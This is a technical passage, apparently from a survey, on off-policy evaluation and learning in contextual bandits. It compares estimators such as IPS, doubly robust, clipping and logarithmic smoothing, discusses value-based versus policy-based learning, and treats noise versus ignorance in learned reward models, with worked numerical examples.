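Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, prove that no estimator can avoid the noise term in the worst case. If the contexts vary continuously, so that none occurs twice, and the log is long enough, then every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least

( E[w²σ²] + E[w²R²] ) / (700n)

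where σ²(x,a) and R(x,a) are the largest noise variance and the largest expected reward that the analyst considers possible. The first part of the proof uses the difficulty of estimating a mean from noisy rewards. The second part uses rewards with no noise at all, but it sets the reward of each pair of context and action to either R or 0 at random. Because no context repeats, the rewards in the log don't help to predict the others, and differences between contexts do as much harm as noise.

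IPS and the doubly robust estimator both match this bound up to a constant factor. If every context occurs often, the learner can estimate the average reward of each context-action pair, so the second part of the bound disappears. That leaves only the noise term, which the direct method matches and IPS does not. Estimators within a factor of 700 of the bound can also perform very differently in practice. In Wang, Agarwal and Dudík's experiments, the doubly robust estimator easily beat IPS, and the direct method sometimes beat both by a wide margin. They therefore propose an estimator called SWITCH, which uses the reward model for actions with large weights and the logged rewards for the rest.

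A site can also reduce the variance by estimating the propensities from the log, even if it knows the true ones. In 1,000 rows, an ad with a propensity of 10% might appear 120 times by chance. Weights of 10 would then make the IPS estimate about a fifth too high. The estimated propensity is 12%, which gives weights of 8.3 and makes the estimate the plain average of the ad's 120 rewards. *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (Narita, Yasui and Yata, 2019) proves that in large samples this method has the same variance as the doubly robust estimator with a perfect model, which is the lowest possible for a broad class of estimators. Using logs from CyberAgent, a Japanese advertising company, rather than a trial, Narita, Yasui and Yata estimated that showing each type of user the best ad design would raise the click rate by 10–15%. The gain was statistically significant with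 estimated propensities but not with the true ones.

### Why the highest estimate is often a lucky one

A learner that searches for the policy with the highest estimated value may choose one that scored well by chance. The rewards in that policy's rows may have been high by luck, which is also what misleads the greedy rule, or its rows may have appeared more often than their propensities implied.

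Suppose a log has 1,000 rows from one context. The site showed a good ad 99% of the time, and visitors clicked on it in 594 of 990 showings. It showed each of 20 other ads with probability 0.05%, and their true click rate is 40%. There is a 98% chance that at least one of these 20 ads got a click. If an ad was shown once and clicked, its row has a weight of 2,000, so its IPS estimate is 2,000/1,000, a click rate of 200%. The good ad's estimate is 60%. The site would show each rare ad 0.5 times on average, so showing one once by chance doubles its estimate.

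Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins (2023), in *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism*, describe the same problem in the standard regret bound for IPS learning. The bound depends on the largest variance of any policy the learner considers, so one poor policy with high variance can make the bound loose even if the log covers the best policy well.

### Penalising the variance of a policy

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, apply the idea of a lower confidence bound to whole policies. Their learner picks the policy with the highest

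V̂_M(π) − λ · √( S²(π)/n )

Here V̂_M is an IPS estimate with weights capped at M, S² is the sample variance of the weighted rewards, and λ sets the strength of the variance penalty. The formula extends Maurer and Pontil's variance-based bound to many policies at once. S² is large when either the rewards or the weights are noisy, so the penalty accounts for both reward noise and poor coverage. The main term of the regret bound now depends on the variance of the best policy instead of the largest variance of any policy.

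In the example, ignoring the cap, the good ad's penalty is 0.016λ and the lucky ad's is 2λ, so the learner chooses the good ad if λ is above about 0.71. But there is a 30% chance that some rare ad got at least two clicks. An ad with two clicks has an estimate of 4 and a penalty of 2.8λ, so λ must be above 1.2 for the learner to choose the good ad over it. The theorem behind the method requires λ above 9.7 for 95% confidence, which is too cautious for most uses. Swaminathan and Joachims suggest choosing λ and M by testing the learned policies on held-out data.

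The method also requires rewards to be at least zero. Suppose a site records a click as 0 and a miss as −1. A policy that never takes any logged action gets an estimate of 0, the highest possible value, with no variance. The site can avoid this by subtracting the lowest possible reward from every reward and dividing by the range, which gives an untested action the lowest possible estimate instead.

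The variance penalty is hard to compute for large sets of policies because it doesn't split into one term per row, as most training methods require. Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins replace it with a penalty that does:

β · (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_a π(a|xᵢ)/π₀(a|xᵢ)

This penalty lets the learner use ordinary classification software, and it generally improved on IPS without a penalty across 24 simulated settings. Its guarantee is weaker than the variance penalty's. The formula does not use the rewards, so it penalises two actions with the same coverage equally, even if one has noisier rewards.

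### Clipping, self-normalisation and logarithmic smoothing

Capping the weights is called clipping, and learners often use it without the variance penalty:

V̂_M(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ min(M, wᵢ) · rᵢ

For the ad that the site showed 10% of the time, a cap of M = 5 halves every weight. The variance per row falls from 4.75 to 1.19, but the estimate converges to 25% instead of 50%. Clipping at this level reduces the mean squared error only if the log has fewer than about 57 rows, because with more rows the squared bias exceeds the reduction in variance.

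Self-normalisation needs no such setting. It divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rows:

V̂_SN(π) = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The weights average 1 in theory, but in the example with the lucky ad they average 2. In *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) use the term "propensity overfitting" for a learner exploiting such errors. They found that self-normalisation, which divides the estimate by the average weight, consistently improved the policies learned in several classification tasks. It corrects for luck in the logging but not in the rewards, so the lucky ad's estimate falls from 200% to 100%, which is still higher than the good ad's.

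*Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) notes that self-normalisation adds a small bias, which vanishes as the log grows, and argues for subtracting a baseline β from the rewards instead:

β + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ(rᵢ − β)

This is the doubly robust estimator with the same prediction for every action. In large samples, self-normalisation has the same variance as this formula with β set to the policy's value, so the best β does at least as well. In the 10% example, β = 0.5 lowers the variance from 4.75 to 2.5. But a baseline can be dangerous in learning, because an action that never appears in the log gets an estimate of β and so looks average instead of bad.

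Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, replace the hard cap with a logarithm. For rewards between 0 and 1, their estimate is

V̂_LS(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/λ) · ln(1 + λwᵢrᵢ)

Small weighted rewards hardly change, while large ones grow only logarithmically. Expanding the logarithm gives wr − λ(wr)²/2 + λ²(wr)³/3 and so on, so the formula contains a penalty on large weighted rewards. A higher λ lowers the variance, which is at most 1/(λn), but increases the bias. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's true value satisfies

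V(π) ≥ V̂_LS(π) − ln(1/δ)/(λn)

The last term is the same for every policy, so when a learner compares a fixed list of policies, the policy with the highest estimate also has the highest lower bound, and the learner needs no separate penalty. With m policies, δ/m replaces δ so that all the bounds hold at the same time.

The table shows each method applied to the good ad and to a rare ad that was shown once and clicked once. The last row is for the log-sum-exponential estimator, which the next part explains.

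| Method | Good ad | Lucky ad |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.600 | 2.000 |
| Self-normalisation | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1 | 0.584 | 0.000 |
| Clipping, M = 20 | 0.600 | 0.020 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.05 | 0.585 | 0.092 |
| Log-sum-exponential, λ = −0.1 | 0.588 | 0.010 |

The last four methods choose the good ad, but they would still choose it if the rare ad's true click rate were 90%. Choosing single actions by a lower confidence bound has the same weakness.

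### Heavy-tailed rewards

Clipping limits the weights but not the rewards. If a visitor spends $50,000 on a site where most purchases are under $50, that one row can dominate the estimate even if its weight is 1. Sakhi and colleagues find that, under their simpler bound, capping the weights alone is best only when the rewards are yes-or-no, and capping the product of weight and reward, wr, is better for other rewards.

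Behnamnia and colleagues designed their log-sum-exponential (LSE) estimator for rewards with no upper limit:

V̂_LSE(π) = (1/λ) · ln( (1/n) Σᵢ exp(λwᵢrᵢ) ), with λ < 0

When λ is negative, each exponential lies between 0 and 1 however large the reward is, so a single row can change their average by at most 1/n. The logarithm converts this average back to the scale of the rewards. As λ approaches zero, the estimate approaches IPS.

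Their guarantee needs only a limit ν on the average of (wr)^(1+ε), for some ε between 0 and 1. The variance can be infinite if ε is below 1. For a finite set of policies and λ = −n^(−1/(1+ε)), the regret is at most of order

n^(−ε/(1+ε))

When ε is 1, this is the usual 1/√n rate. When ε is 0.5, the rate is n^(−1/3), so reducing the bound tenfold takes a thousand times as much data instead of a hundred times.

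Behnamnia and colleagues compared LSE at λ = −0.1 with the plain average on the draws described in the first section, which came from a Pareto distribution with a mean of 1 and infinite variance. With 1,000 draws, the mean squared error was 0.06 for LSE and 1.02 for the average, though a few extreme samples account for most of the 1.02. LSE was too low by 0.16 on average, and this bias was the same with 10,000 draws because λ was fixed. Under the theory, λ would be about −0.01 for 1,000 draws.

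The bias can reverse a ranking if the large rewards are real rather than noise. Suppose ad A earns $1 from every visitor, while ad B earns $100 from 2% of visitors and nothing from the rest, an average of $2. With λ = −0.1 and weights of 1, a long log gives LSE estimates of $1 for A and $0.20 for B. With λ = −0.01, B's estimate rises to $1.27 and the ranking is correct. The choice of λ therefore matters for a site with rare but valuable sales.

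In another test, Behnamnia and colleagues estimated a policy's value from 1,000 rows with extremely heavy-tailed weighted rewards. Over 10,000 runs, the mean squared error was 0.67 for LSE, 0.78 for logarithmic smoothing and about 134 for both clipping and self-normalisation. LSE underestimated the true value by about a tenth. Logarithmic smoothing did nearly as well as LSE, which suggests that most of the gain comes from limiting large products wr, as both methods do.

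They also tested learning from corrupted rewards on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten character images. A reward of 1 for a correct label switched to 0 with a probability of 10% or 50%. The table gives the learned policies' accuracy, averaged over three runs, for a good and a poor logging policy.

| Logging policy | Switching probability | LSE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (88.1% accurate) | 10% | 89.3% | 89.1% |
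| Good (88.1% accurate) | 50% | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| Poor (79.4% accurate) | 10% | 88.3% | 88.2% |
| Poor (79.4% accurate) | 50% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

LSE was the best method in two of the four cases, and the gaps between it and the best alternative were small. Some other methods did much worse. BanditNet, an older method for training neural networks on logged rewards, fell from 85% to 63% with the poor logging policy when the switching probability was 50%. The test is probably milder than that probability suggests, because if rewards switch only from 1 to 0, the noise reduces every action's expected reward by the same proportion and the best action stays the best. Switching rewards in both directions with 50% probability would have removed all information about which actions were better.

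Errors in the propensities lowered accuracy more. With the largest errors tested, LSE still did better than the other methods but reached only 86.1% accuracy, below that of the good logging policy.

The theorem for noisy rewards adds a term that grows with the difference between the true and corrupted reward distributions, and more data doesn't remove this term. Moving λ further from zero reduces it but increases the bias.

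### Choosing what to log

All these estimators take the log as given, but a site can sometimes choose the logging policy with later estimates in mind. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which policy gives IPS the smallest error for yes-or-no rewards. If the site knows both the policy it wants to evaluate and the click rates, the logging policy should be

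π₀(a|x) ∝ π(a|x) · √q(x,a)

Suppose the new policy would show two ads equally often, and their click rates are 64% and 4%. The square roots of these rates are 0.8 and 0.2, so the logging policy should show the first ad 80% of the time. The variance per row is then 0.134, compared with 0.224 for a direct trial of the new policy. The logging policy also earns more clicks, 52% compared with 34%. Offline evaluation can therefore be more precise than a direct trial if the site chooses the logging policy for that purpose.

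In practice, the site has only noisy predictions of the click rates, since it would not need the estimate if it knew them. Suppose it correctly predicts 4% for the second ad but only 1% for the first. The formula would then give the first ad only a third of the showings, and the variance would rise to 0.38, worse than in a direct trial. Douglas and colleagues prove that noise in the predictions inflates the variance, and they recommend moving each prediction towards the average for its context. Moving both predictions halfway to their average of 2.5% would reduce the variance to 0.28. Moving them all the way would make the formula give the new policy itself, which is the same as a direct trial.

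The logging policy can be selective only if it still covers every action the new policy might choose. In one simulation with 10,000 actions, Douglas and colleagues evaluated a policy that chose at random among the ten best. Logging only the ten actions with the highest predicted rewards gave as accurate an estimate from 1,000 rows as uniform logging gave from 100,000. But if the predictions leave one of the new policy's actions out of the top ten, the log contains no rewards for it, and IPS counts its contribution as zero. If the site knows neither the click rates nor the policy it will later evaluate, uniform logging has the smallest worst-case error. When the site has partial knowledge, Douglas and colleagues suggest policies that favour actions with high predictions but still try others.

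### When the important reward arrives late

Some rewards arrive too late for a learner to use. A company that sends push notifications may care about purchases weeks later, so it trains its learner on a faster signal such as opens. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) study how the usual offline checks can then lead a company to choose the wrong reward or policy. They built simulated data with known answers and applied their checks to notifications at Thumbtack, an online marketplace for local services.

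The fast signal can rank messages wrongly even when it correlates well with the final outcome across users. In one simulation that correlation was 0.77, but the messages with the worst final outcomes raised the signal most, so ranking messages by average signal exactly reversed their true order. A policy that maximised the signal chose the worst message and did 50% worse on the final outcome than choosing at random. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the average signal with the average final outcome across messages, not only comparing the two across users. In the Thumbtack data, the comparison across messages gave a correlation of −0.80, but with only five messages the result was very uncertain.

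Average success rates can also hide the benefit of choosing messages by context. In another simulation, each of five groups of users had its own best message, which succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 15% for the others. Every message did equally well overall, and a standard test found no difference between them. But a policy that used the context succeeded twice as often as random choice, and a doubly robust estimate measured this gain correctly.

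Real gains are usually much smaller, and importance weights make them hard to detect. If a site sends five messages equally often, a policy that always picks one message in each context matches the logged message in only about a fifth of the rows. With a purchase rate of 5%, even a perfect reward model leaves a variance of 5 × 0.0475, or about 0.24 per row. Detecting an improvement from 5% to 5.25% with a standard error half that size takes about 150,000 rows. Lee and colleagues warn that a carelessly computed confidence interval can make every policy in such a comparison look significantly better when none is.

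An offline estimate also measures a fixed policy, so it doesn't show how quickly a learner would find that policy. Two signals can have equal estimates even if one supports faster learning because it gives feedback far more often. Lee and colleagues check learning speed by replaying a randomised log one row at a time and letting the learner update only when its choice matches the logged message. Few rows match, so they trust the order of the learning curves but not their exact heights.

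Even a correct estimate of a policy's gain can be misread. Suppose no message suits some users better than others, but the log is too noisy to show which message is best overall. A policy that uses the context may spread its choices over several messages and beat the single message that the company would have picked. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation where personalisation had no true benefit. They recommend comparing such a policy with both the best message that the company could have identified from the training data and the truly best message. If the policy beats only the first, its advantage comes from not relying on one poorly chosen message, rather than from matching messages to users.

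## Fitting noisy rewards with large neural networks

A neural network with enough parameters can interpolate the logged rewards, meaning it matches each one exactly, noise included. Classical guarantees assume a small set of candidate models, so they are useless at this scale, yet very large networks often label new images accurately. In 2021, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that whether large networks also learn well from logged rewards depends on what the network learns to output.

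A value-based learner trains the network to predict rewards, then picks the action with the highest prediction in each context. A policy-based learner trains the network to output action probabilities that maximise the IPS estimate of the policy's value. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a practical reason to prefer value-based learning. Finding the policy with the highest average reward is computationally intractable even for fairly simple sets of policies, whereas gradient descent can often solve a regression problem.

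### Three sources of regret

Brandfonbrener and colleagues split a learner's expected regret into three parts:

regret = [V(π*) − V(π_C)] + [V(π_C) − V(π_F)] + [V(π_F) − V(π_B)]

Here π_C is the best policy the network can represent, π_F is the policy it would learn from full feedback (every action's reward in every row), and π_B is the policy it learns from the actual log. The first bracket is the approximation error, which is small for a large network. The second is the estimation error, which comes from a limited number of contexts and noisy rewards. The third is the bandit error, which comes from having only the logged action's reward. A learner with no bandit error can still do badly, because the harm from reward noise counts as estimation error.

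### Why a policy-based learner copies the log

Suppose a visitor would spend $1 after seeing ad 1 and $2 after seeing ad 2, and the site picks an ad by flipping a coin. If the coin picks ad 1, this row adds 1 × π(1|x)/0.5, or 2π(1|x), to the policy-based learner's total. A network that can fit each row separately maximises this by always showing ad 1 to that visitor. If the coin picks ad 2, the row adds 4π(2|x), and the network always shows ad 2 instead. Either way, the learned policy copies the coin flip. The importance weight doesn't prevent this, because it changes the size of the gain but not the choice that maximises it.

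For the value-based learner, the same row adds a squared error of (q̂(x,1) − 1)² or (q̂(x,2) − 2)². Predictions of $1 and $2 minimise both, so the coin flip doesn't change the best predictions, though the learner still has to infer the missing reward from similar visitors.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues call an objective action-stable at a context if, with the rewards held fixed, the same output is optimal no matter which action the log contains. Squared error is always action-stable. A policy objective that multiplies π(a|x) by a number f(a) is action-stable only if f(a) is positive for exactly one action. If f(a) is positive for several actions, the learner copies whichever of them the log contains. If f(a) is negative for every action, the learner avoids the logged action.

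Subtracting a baseline of $1.50 from each reward would solve the problem here, because ad 1 would then have a negative reward and ad 2 a positive one. But the baseline must separate the best action from all the others in every context. Finding such a baseline is generally as hard as learning to predict the rewards.

### How randomness in the log affects each learner

Let τ be the lowest probability that the logging policy gives to any action. The value-based learner's regret satisfies

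V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ (2/√τ) · √( E[(q − q̂)²] )

where the average runs over the logged contexts and actions. The proof starts like the one for the greedy rule: the learner loses at most its error on the best action plus its error on the chosen one. The average size of an error is at most the root of the mean squared error. And since the logging policy tries every action with probability at least τ, the mean squared error under any other policy is at most 1/τ times that in the log.

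For the policy-based learner, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a lower bound for problems with two actions. Its expected regret on the logged contexts is at least

τ · E[ p_u(x) · Δ(x) ]

where Δ(x) is the gap between the two expected rewards and p_u(x) is the probability that the objective is unstable. If every visitor is like the one above, the coin flip gives τ = 0.5 and the bound is $0.50, exactly the regret of copying a coin flip. If the site had shown the better ad to 90% of visitors, τ would be 0.1 and the bound $0.10.

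A more random log therefore hurts the policy-based learner in this case but helps the value-based one, whose multiplier 2/√τ falls from 6.3 at τ = 0.1 to 2.8 at τ = 0.5. The comparison depends on the log mostly showing the better ad. If the site had shown the worse ad to 90% of visitors, copying the log would lose $0.90.

The lower bound covers only contexts in the log, and a network might do better on new ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues rule this out for a much simpler model, the nearest-neighbour rule, which treats each new context like the most similar one in the log. If two actions always give rewards of 1 and 2 and the logged actions were chosen by coin flips, the policy-based version's regret is 0.5 however long the log is, while the value-based version's regret goes to zero as the log grows. They conjecture that similar bounds hold for neural networks but could not prove it.

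### Tests on simulated data and photographs

Their first experiment used two actions, contexts of ten numbers, 100 training rows and a network with 512 hidden units. Rewards could be positive or negative, so the policy objective was unstable whenever both actions' rewards had the same sign, which happens in roughly three quarters of contexts. They kept the contexts and rewards fixed, redrew the logged actions 20 times and trained new networks each time. The policy-based networks learned very different policies from one draw to the next, while the value-based ones changed little. Over 50 fresh datasets, the value-based learner had essentially no bandit error, while the policy-based learner had a large bandit error.

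The second experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each label was an action, and only the correct one earned a reward. The policy-based learner got rewards of either 1.1 for a correct label and 0.1 for a wrong one, or 0.9 and −0.1. The two pairs differ by a constant 0.2, so the best label is the same under both. But with the first pair, the network gains by copying the logged label in every row, including the wrong labels, which make up 90% of rows when the log picks labels at random. With the second pair, it gains only by copying correct labels.

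With the first pair, the policy-based learner had the largest bandit error on both logs. The value-based learner had the smallest, although the policy-based learner with the second pair did about as well on the log from a hand-made logging policy. These results come from one training run per method. The fix works only because each photograph has exactly one correct label. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that most earlier experiments used classification data with rewards of 1 and 0, which hides the instability.

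### When the value-based learner fits the noise

Neither experiment had much reward noise. The CIFAR-10 rewards had none, and in the simulation the typical gap between the two actions' expected rewards was about four times the standard deviation of the noise. The upper bound is useful only if the prediction error is small, which may not be true of a network that interpolates noisy rewards.

The nearest-neighbour rule shows how this can fail. It predicts each action's reward from the most similar context where the log contains that action, so it ranks the actions by one reward each. The earlier misranking formula implies that, with a gap of 0.1, the rule picks the worse of two actions 24% of the time if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 47% of the time if the standard deviation is 1, however long the log is. Full feedback would not help, so all of this regret is estimation error.

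Statisticians call overfitting benign if the extra error it causes vanishes as the amount of data grows, tempered if that error settles at a moderate level, and catastrophic if it stays severe. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) argues that an interpolating classifier always stores all the noise in its training labels, and that benign and tempered overfitting differ only in how much of the stored noise affects predictions on new inputs.

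*Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) finds all three kinds of overfitting in one rule, which averages the training labels with weights inversely proportional to distance raised to the power k. With d input features, overfitting is benign only when k equals d. Some error remains when k is higher, because the nearest points count for too much, while a lower k gives distant points too much weight and can cause large errors even if very few labels are wrong.

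*Deep lifts* (2026) notes that experiments with neural networks on noisy data typically find tempered overfitting. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which two-layer networks overfit benignly when the number of features exceeds roughly n² log n for n training rows, or about seven million features for 1,000 rows. With a single feature, the same result gives only tempered overfitting. The paper also describes another result for networks with a single input, in which overfitting is tempered under absolute error but catastrophic under squared error. The upper bound on regret uses squared error, so it can be useless even when the actual regret is moderate.

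On a site with noisy clicks, a value-based network that fits every reward will therefore probably have some lasting regret. Stopping training early, or limiting the fit in some other way, makes the network average over similar visitors instead.

### Doubly robust learning and cross-fitting

Combining a reward model with importance weights does not avoid these problems. The doubly robust estimate adds the correction w(r − q̂) to the model's predictions. If the model interpolates the same rows, this correction is always zero. A large enough policy network then learns to pick the action with the highest predicted reward, so doubly robust learning becomes value-based learning.

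Cross-fitting keeps the correction by training the reward model on one part of the log, using it to correct the estimate on another part, and then swapping the parts. But the correction now contains reward noise, which can make the policy objective unstable even if the reward model is perfect.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with two actions that the log contains equally often. Action 1 always pays 0, and action 2 pays 1 or −2 with equal probability, an average of −0.5. If a row contains action 2 with a reward of 1, it contributes

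−0.5·π(2|x) + 2·π(2|x)·(1 − (−0.5)) = 2.5·π(2|x)

so an interpolating policy picks action 2 there. This happens in a quarter of rows and costs 0.125 per row on average. Picking the action with the higher prediction from the same perfect model would cost nothing.

### When copying the log helps

The bandit error can be negative. Suppose experienced staff choose between two actions and pick the better one 95% of the time. The expected rewards are 10 and 10.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With full feedback, an interpolating learner picks whichever action had the higher reward in each row. It picks the wrong one 47% of the time, so its regret is 0.047. A policy-based learner copies the staff, and its regret on the logged contexts is 0.005. The staff's choices carry more information than the rewards, much as in the earlier case where copying the most frequent action beat the LCB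 rule.

Later work on language models uses this effect deliberately. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) study training on answers produced by an earlier version of the model or by another model. The method they analyse subtracts from each answer's reward a penalty for departing from a reference model and a baseline equal to the average penalised reward for the same prompt. Lowering the baseline slightly has the same effect as adding a term that rewards imitation of the logged answers.

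Cao and colleagues prove that this shift works as pessimism. Without it, their guarantee requires a log that covers every policy the learner might consider, but with a shift proportional to 1/√n, the log only has to cover the policy one wants to match. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, raising the baseline helped, because the random log contained mostly wrong labels and was not worth imitating.

They also show that the unshifted method is value-based learning in another form. It minimises, across answers to the same prompt, the variance of

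r − c · ln( π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) )

where π_ref is the reference model and c sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy makes this quantity the same for every answer, so it stays optimal whichever answers the log contains. That is the property that plain policy objectives lack. However, the analysis assumes that an answer's reward has no noise.

Rewards below the baseline cause a separate problem when there are many possible answers, because the learner finds out what to avoid but not what to do instead. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reports that plain policy-based training of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, on school maths problems worked substantially worse when the training data came from policies less like the current one, and identifies negatively rewarded answers as the main pitfall. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) warns that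 plain training on a poor log can settle on a suboptimal policy, and recommends limiting how far each update moves the policy.

### Very large sets of actions

Policy-based learning can also fail because the training gets stuck. Aouali and Sakhi (2025), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, show that there are problems on which gradient ascent on an IPS estimate makes almost no progress for a number of steps proportional to the number of actions. With a million actions, their proof gives at least 20,000 steps. They recommend replacing the probability π(a|x) with its logarithm and maximising

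(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ · ln π(aᵢ|xᵢ)

where gᵢ is a positive weight that grows with the reward. For policies that are linear in fixed features, this objective has no poor local maxima.

In tests on film, streaming and book data with 60,000 to a million items, these objectives produced better policies than the IPS-based ones, even though they estimate a policy's value very badly. The advantage remained when Aouali and Sakhi randomly replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of rewards with 0 or 0.5. This noise is fairly mild because it leaves the ranking of the actions' expected rewards unchanged.

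The logarithm makes training easier but doesn't make the objective action-stable. A network that can fit each row separately still maximises ln π(a|x) by copying the logged action. Aouali and Sakhi avoided much of this problem by using linear policies, in which users share parameters. They also didn't test a learner that picks the item with the highest predicted reward, so their results don't overturn the 2021 finding that favoured value-based learning.

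*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) gives another reason to be cautious about that finding. It finds that when actions affect later situations, turning predicted values into a policy is often harder than learning the values. In a bandit with a short list of actions, this step only requires picking the action with the highest predicted value.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also limit their claims to logs that include every action and record everything that influenced the choice of action. Policy-based learning may do better if some actions are missing, if an unrecorded factor affected both the action and the reward, or if the actions are continuous. It may also do better with a small model that cannot represent the true rewards, since such a model can still represent a good policy.

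## Telling noise from ignorance in a learned reward model

A cautious learner that treats actions separately can compute each action's penalty from the number of logged rows for that action. A neural network that predicts rewards has no such counts, so the learner needs another measure of uncertainty. Many networks can output one, but it often measures noise in the rewards rather than lack of data. Penalizing noise can make the learner reject the best action no matter how much data it has.

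### The cost of penalising noise

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while another always gives 0.5. The log contains 10,000 rewards for each. The first arm's rewards have a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49. If the learner subtracts one predictive standard deviation from each arm's average, the first arm scores 0.11 and the second 0.50. The learner picks the second arm and loses an average of 0.1 per choice. A million more rows wouldn't help, because the predictive standard deviation would stay near 0.49. The uncertainty about the first arm's average is only 0.49/√10,000, or about 0.005. If the learner subtracts this uncertainty instead, the first arm scores 0.595 and the learner picks it.

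The same penalty can also be too small when data is scarce. The earlier ad got two clicks in two showings, so its sample standard deviation is zero and it would receive no penalty.

Avoiding noise is right when the aim is risk-averse. Someone who will pull one arm once, and needs 0.5 to pay a bill, should pick the second arm, because the first pays nothing 40% of the time. Economists describe such preferences with a utility function that rises more slowly as the reward grows. If the utility of a reward r is √r, the first arm has an expected utility of 0.6 and the second 0.71. Collecting more data does not change these values.

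A website rarely has this reason to avoid noise. Over 10,000 visitors, the first arm would bring 6,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 49, and the second would bring exactly 5,000, so the first is almost certain to bring more. A learner can penalize both risk and ignorance, but it must measure them separately, because more data should shrink only the penalty for ignorance.

### Networks that predict their own noise

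The simplest way to estimate noise is to give the network two outputs for each action, a predicted reward q̂ and a predicted variance s². Training then minimises the average of

½ · [ ln s² + (r − q̂)² / s² ]

over the logged rows. This is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian, without a constant. A large s² raises the first term and a small one raises the second, so the best s² for a given set of predictions is their average squared error. If q̂ is accurate, s² approaches the true noise variance.

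If q̂ is inaccurate, s² also includes its error. For example, if a network is too small to distinguish two groups of visitors, and predicts 0.3 too high for one and 0.3 too low for the other, the estimated noise variance is 0.09 too high. If a network instead fits every logged reward exactly, its squared error on those rows is zero, so training pushes s² towards zero however noisy the rewards are. Estimating the variance on held-out rows avoids this second problem.

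Even a perfect s² doesn't measure ignorance. For the first arm, it should be 0.24 whether the record has 10,000 rows or a million. In contexts unlike any in the record, s² is an extrapolation and can be as wrong as q̂. *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that policies with a learned variance capture only aleatoric uncertainty and are often overconfident when conditions change.

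Distributional methods predict the whole distribution of returns, where a return is the total reward that follows an action. In a bandit, the return is the next reward. With enough data on the first arm, a distributional method learns that 60% of rewards are 1 and 40% are 0. A distribution learned from ten rows could look the same. To measure ignorance, the learner would have to find several distributions that all fit the record and compare their averages.

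### Ensembles, bootstraps and random priors

An ensemble makes this kind of comparison with K separately trained networks. In the version that Charpentier and colleagues describe, each network outputs a mean and a variance. The average of the variances estimates the noise, and the variance of the means estimates the epistemic part. The networks replace the posterior draws in the total-variance formula. If five networks predict means of 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62 for an arm, the epistemic standard deviation is about 0.014.

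How much the networks differ depends partly on how the analyst trains them. Usually they start from different random weights and are trained on the rows in different orders, but this doesn't always make them differ. A linear model trained on squared error with regularisation has a single best solution. If every member of the ensemble reaches it, the estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero, even when the record has only a few rows. Large networks usually reach different solutions, but the differences reflect the training procedure as well as the data.

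The networks in an ensemble can also agree and all be wrong. Suppose a site has only tried discounts of up to 10%, and the click rate rose steadily from 5% to 7% as the discount increased. Five networks might all extend the line and predict a click rate of about 13% for a 40% discount. If such a large discount makes visitors suspicious and the true rate is 6%, all five are wrong by about 7 percentage points, but their predictions are too close together to reveal the error. Charpentier and colleagues note that a finite ensemble isn't guaranteed to produce meaningful uncertainty estimates for extreme inputs. They also found no explicit evidence that its uncertainty reliably shrinks as data comes in.

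Dropout can substitute for an ensemble and takes less compute. It switches off random parts of one network and measures how much the predictions vary between passes. Charpentier and colleagues cite a proof that this variation doesn't shrink to zero with more data. For example, if a model has a single weight and dropout switches it off half the time, half of the predictions are zero and the other half equal the average reward, however long the record is.

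Bootstrapping is a better way to make ensemble members differ. It trains each network on its own version of the record, made by drawing rows at random with replacement. An action's average reward then varies between versions with a variance of about σ²/n, which matches the uncertainty in that average. But resampling can't produce outcomes that the record lacks. If an ad got two clicks in two showings, every version that includes it has a 100% click rate, so the networks trained on those versions all learn a rate that is probably far too high.

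Random priors help in such cases. The learner adds a fixed random function to each network's trainable output. Training adjusts the trainable part to cancel the random function where data is plentiful. Where data is scarce or absent, the random functions remain and the networks' predictions differ. The user chooses the size of these functions, which works like the variance of a Bayesian prior.

Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, get a similar effect from one network called an epinet. It takes a random vector z as an extra input, and each value of z acts like one member of an ensemble. The network also has a fixed random prior. For each row, the learner draws a random vector cᵢ of length 1 and keeps it throughout training. In a bandit, the network would then fit

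rᵢ + s₀ · (cᵢ · z)

instead of the reward rᵢ. The extra term has a different value for each z, so it plays the role of bootstrap noise.

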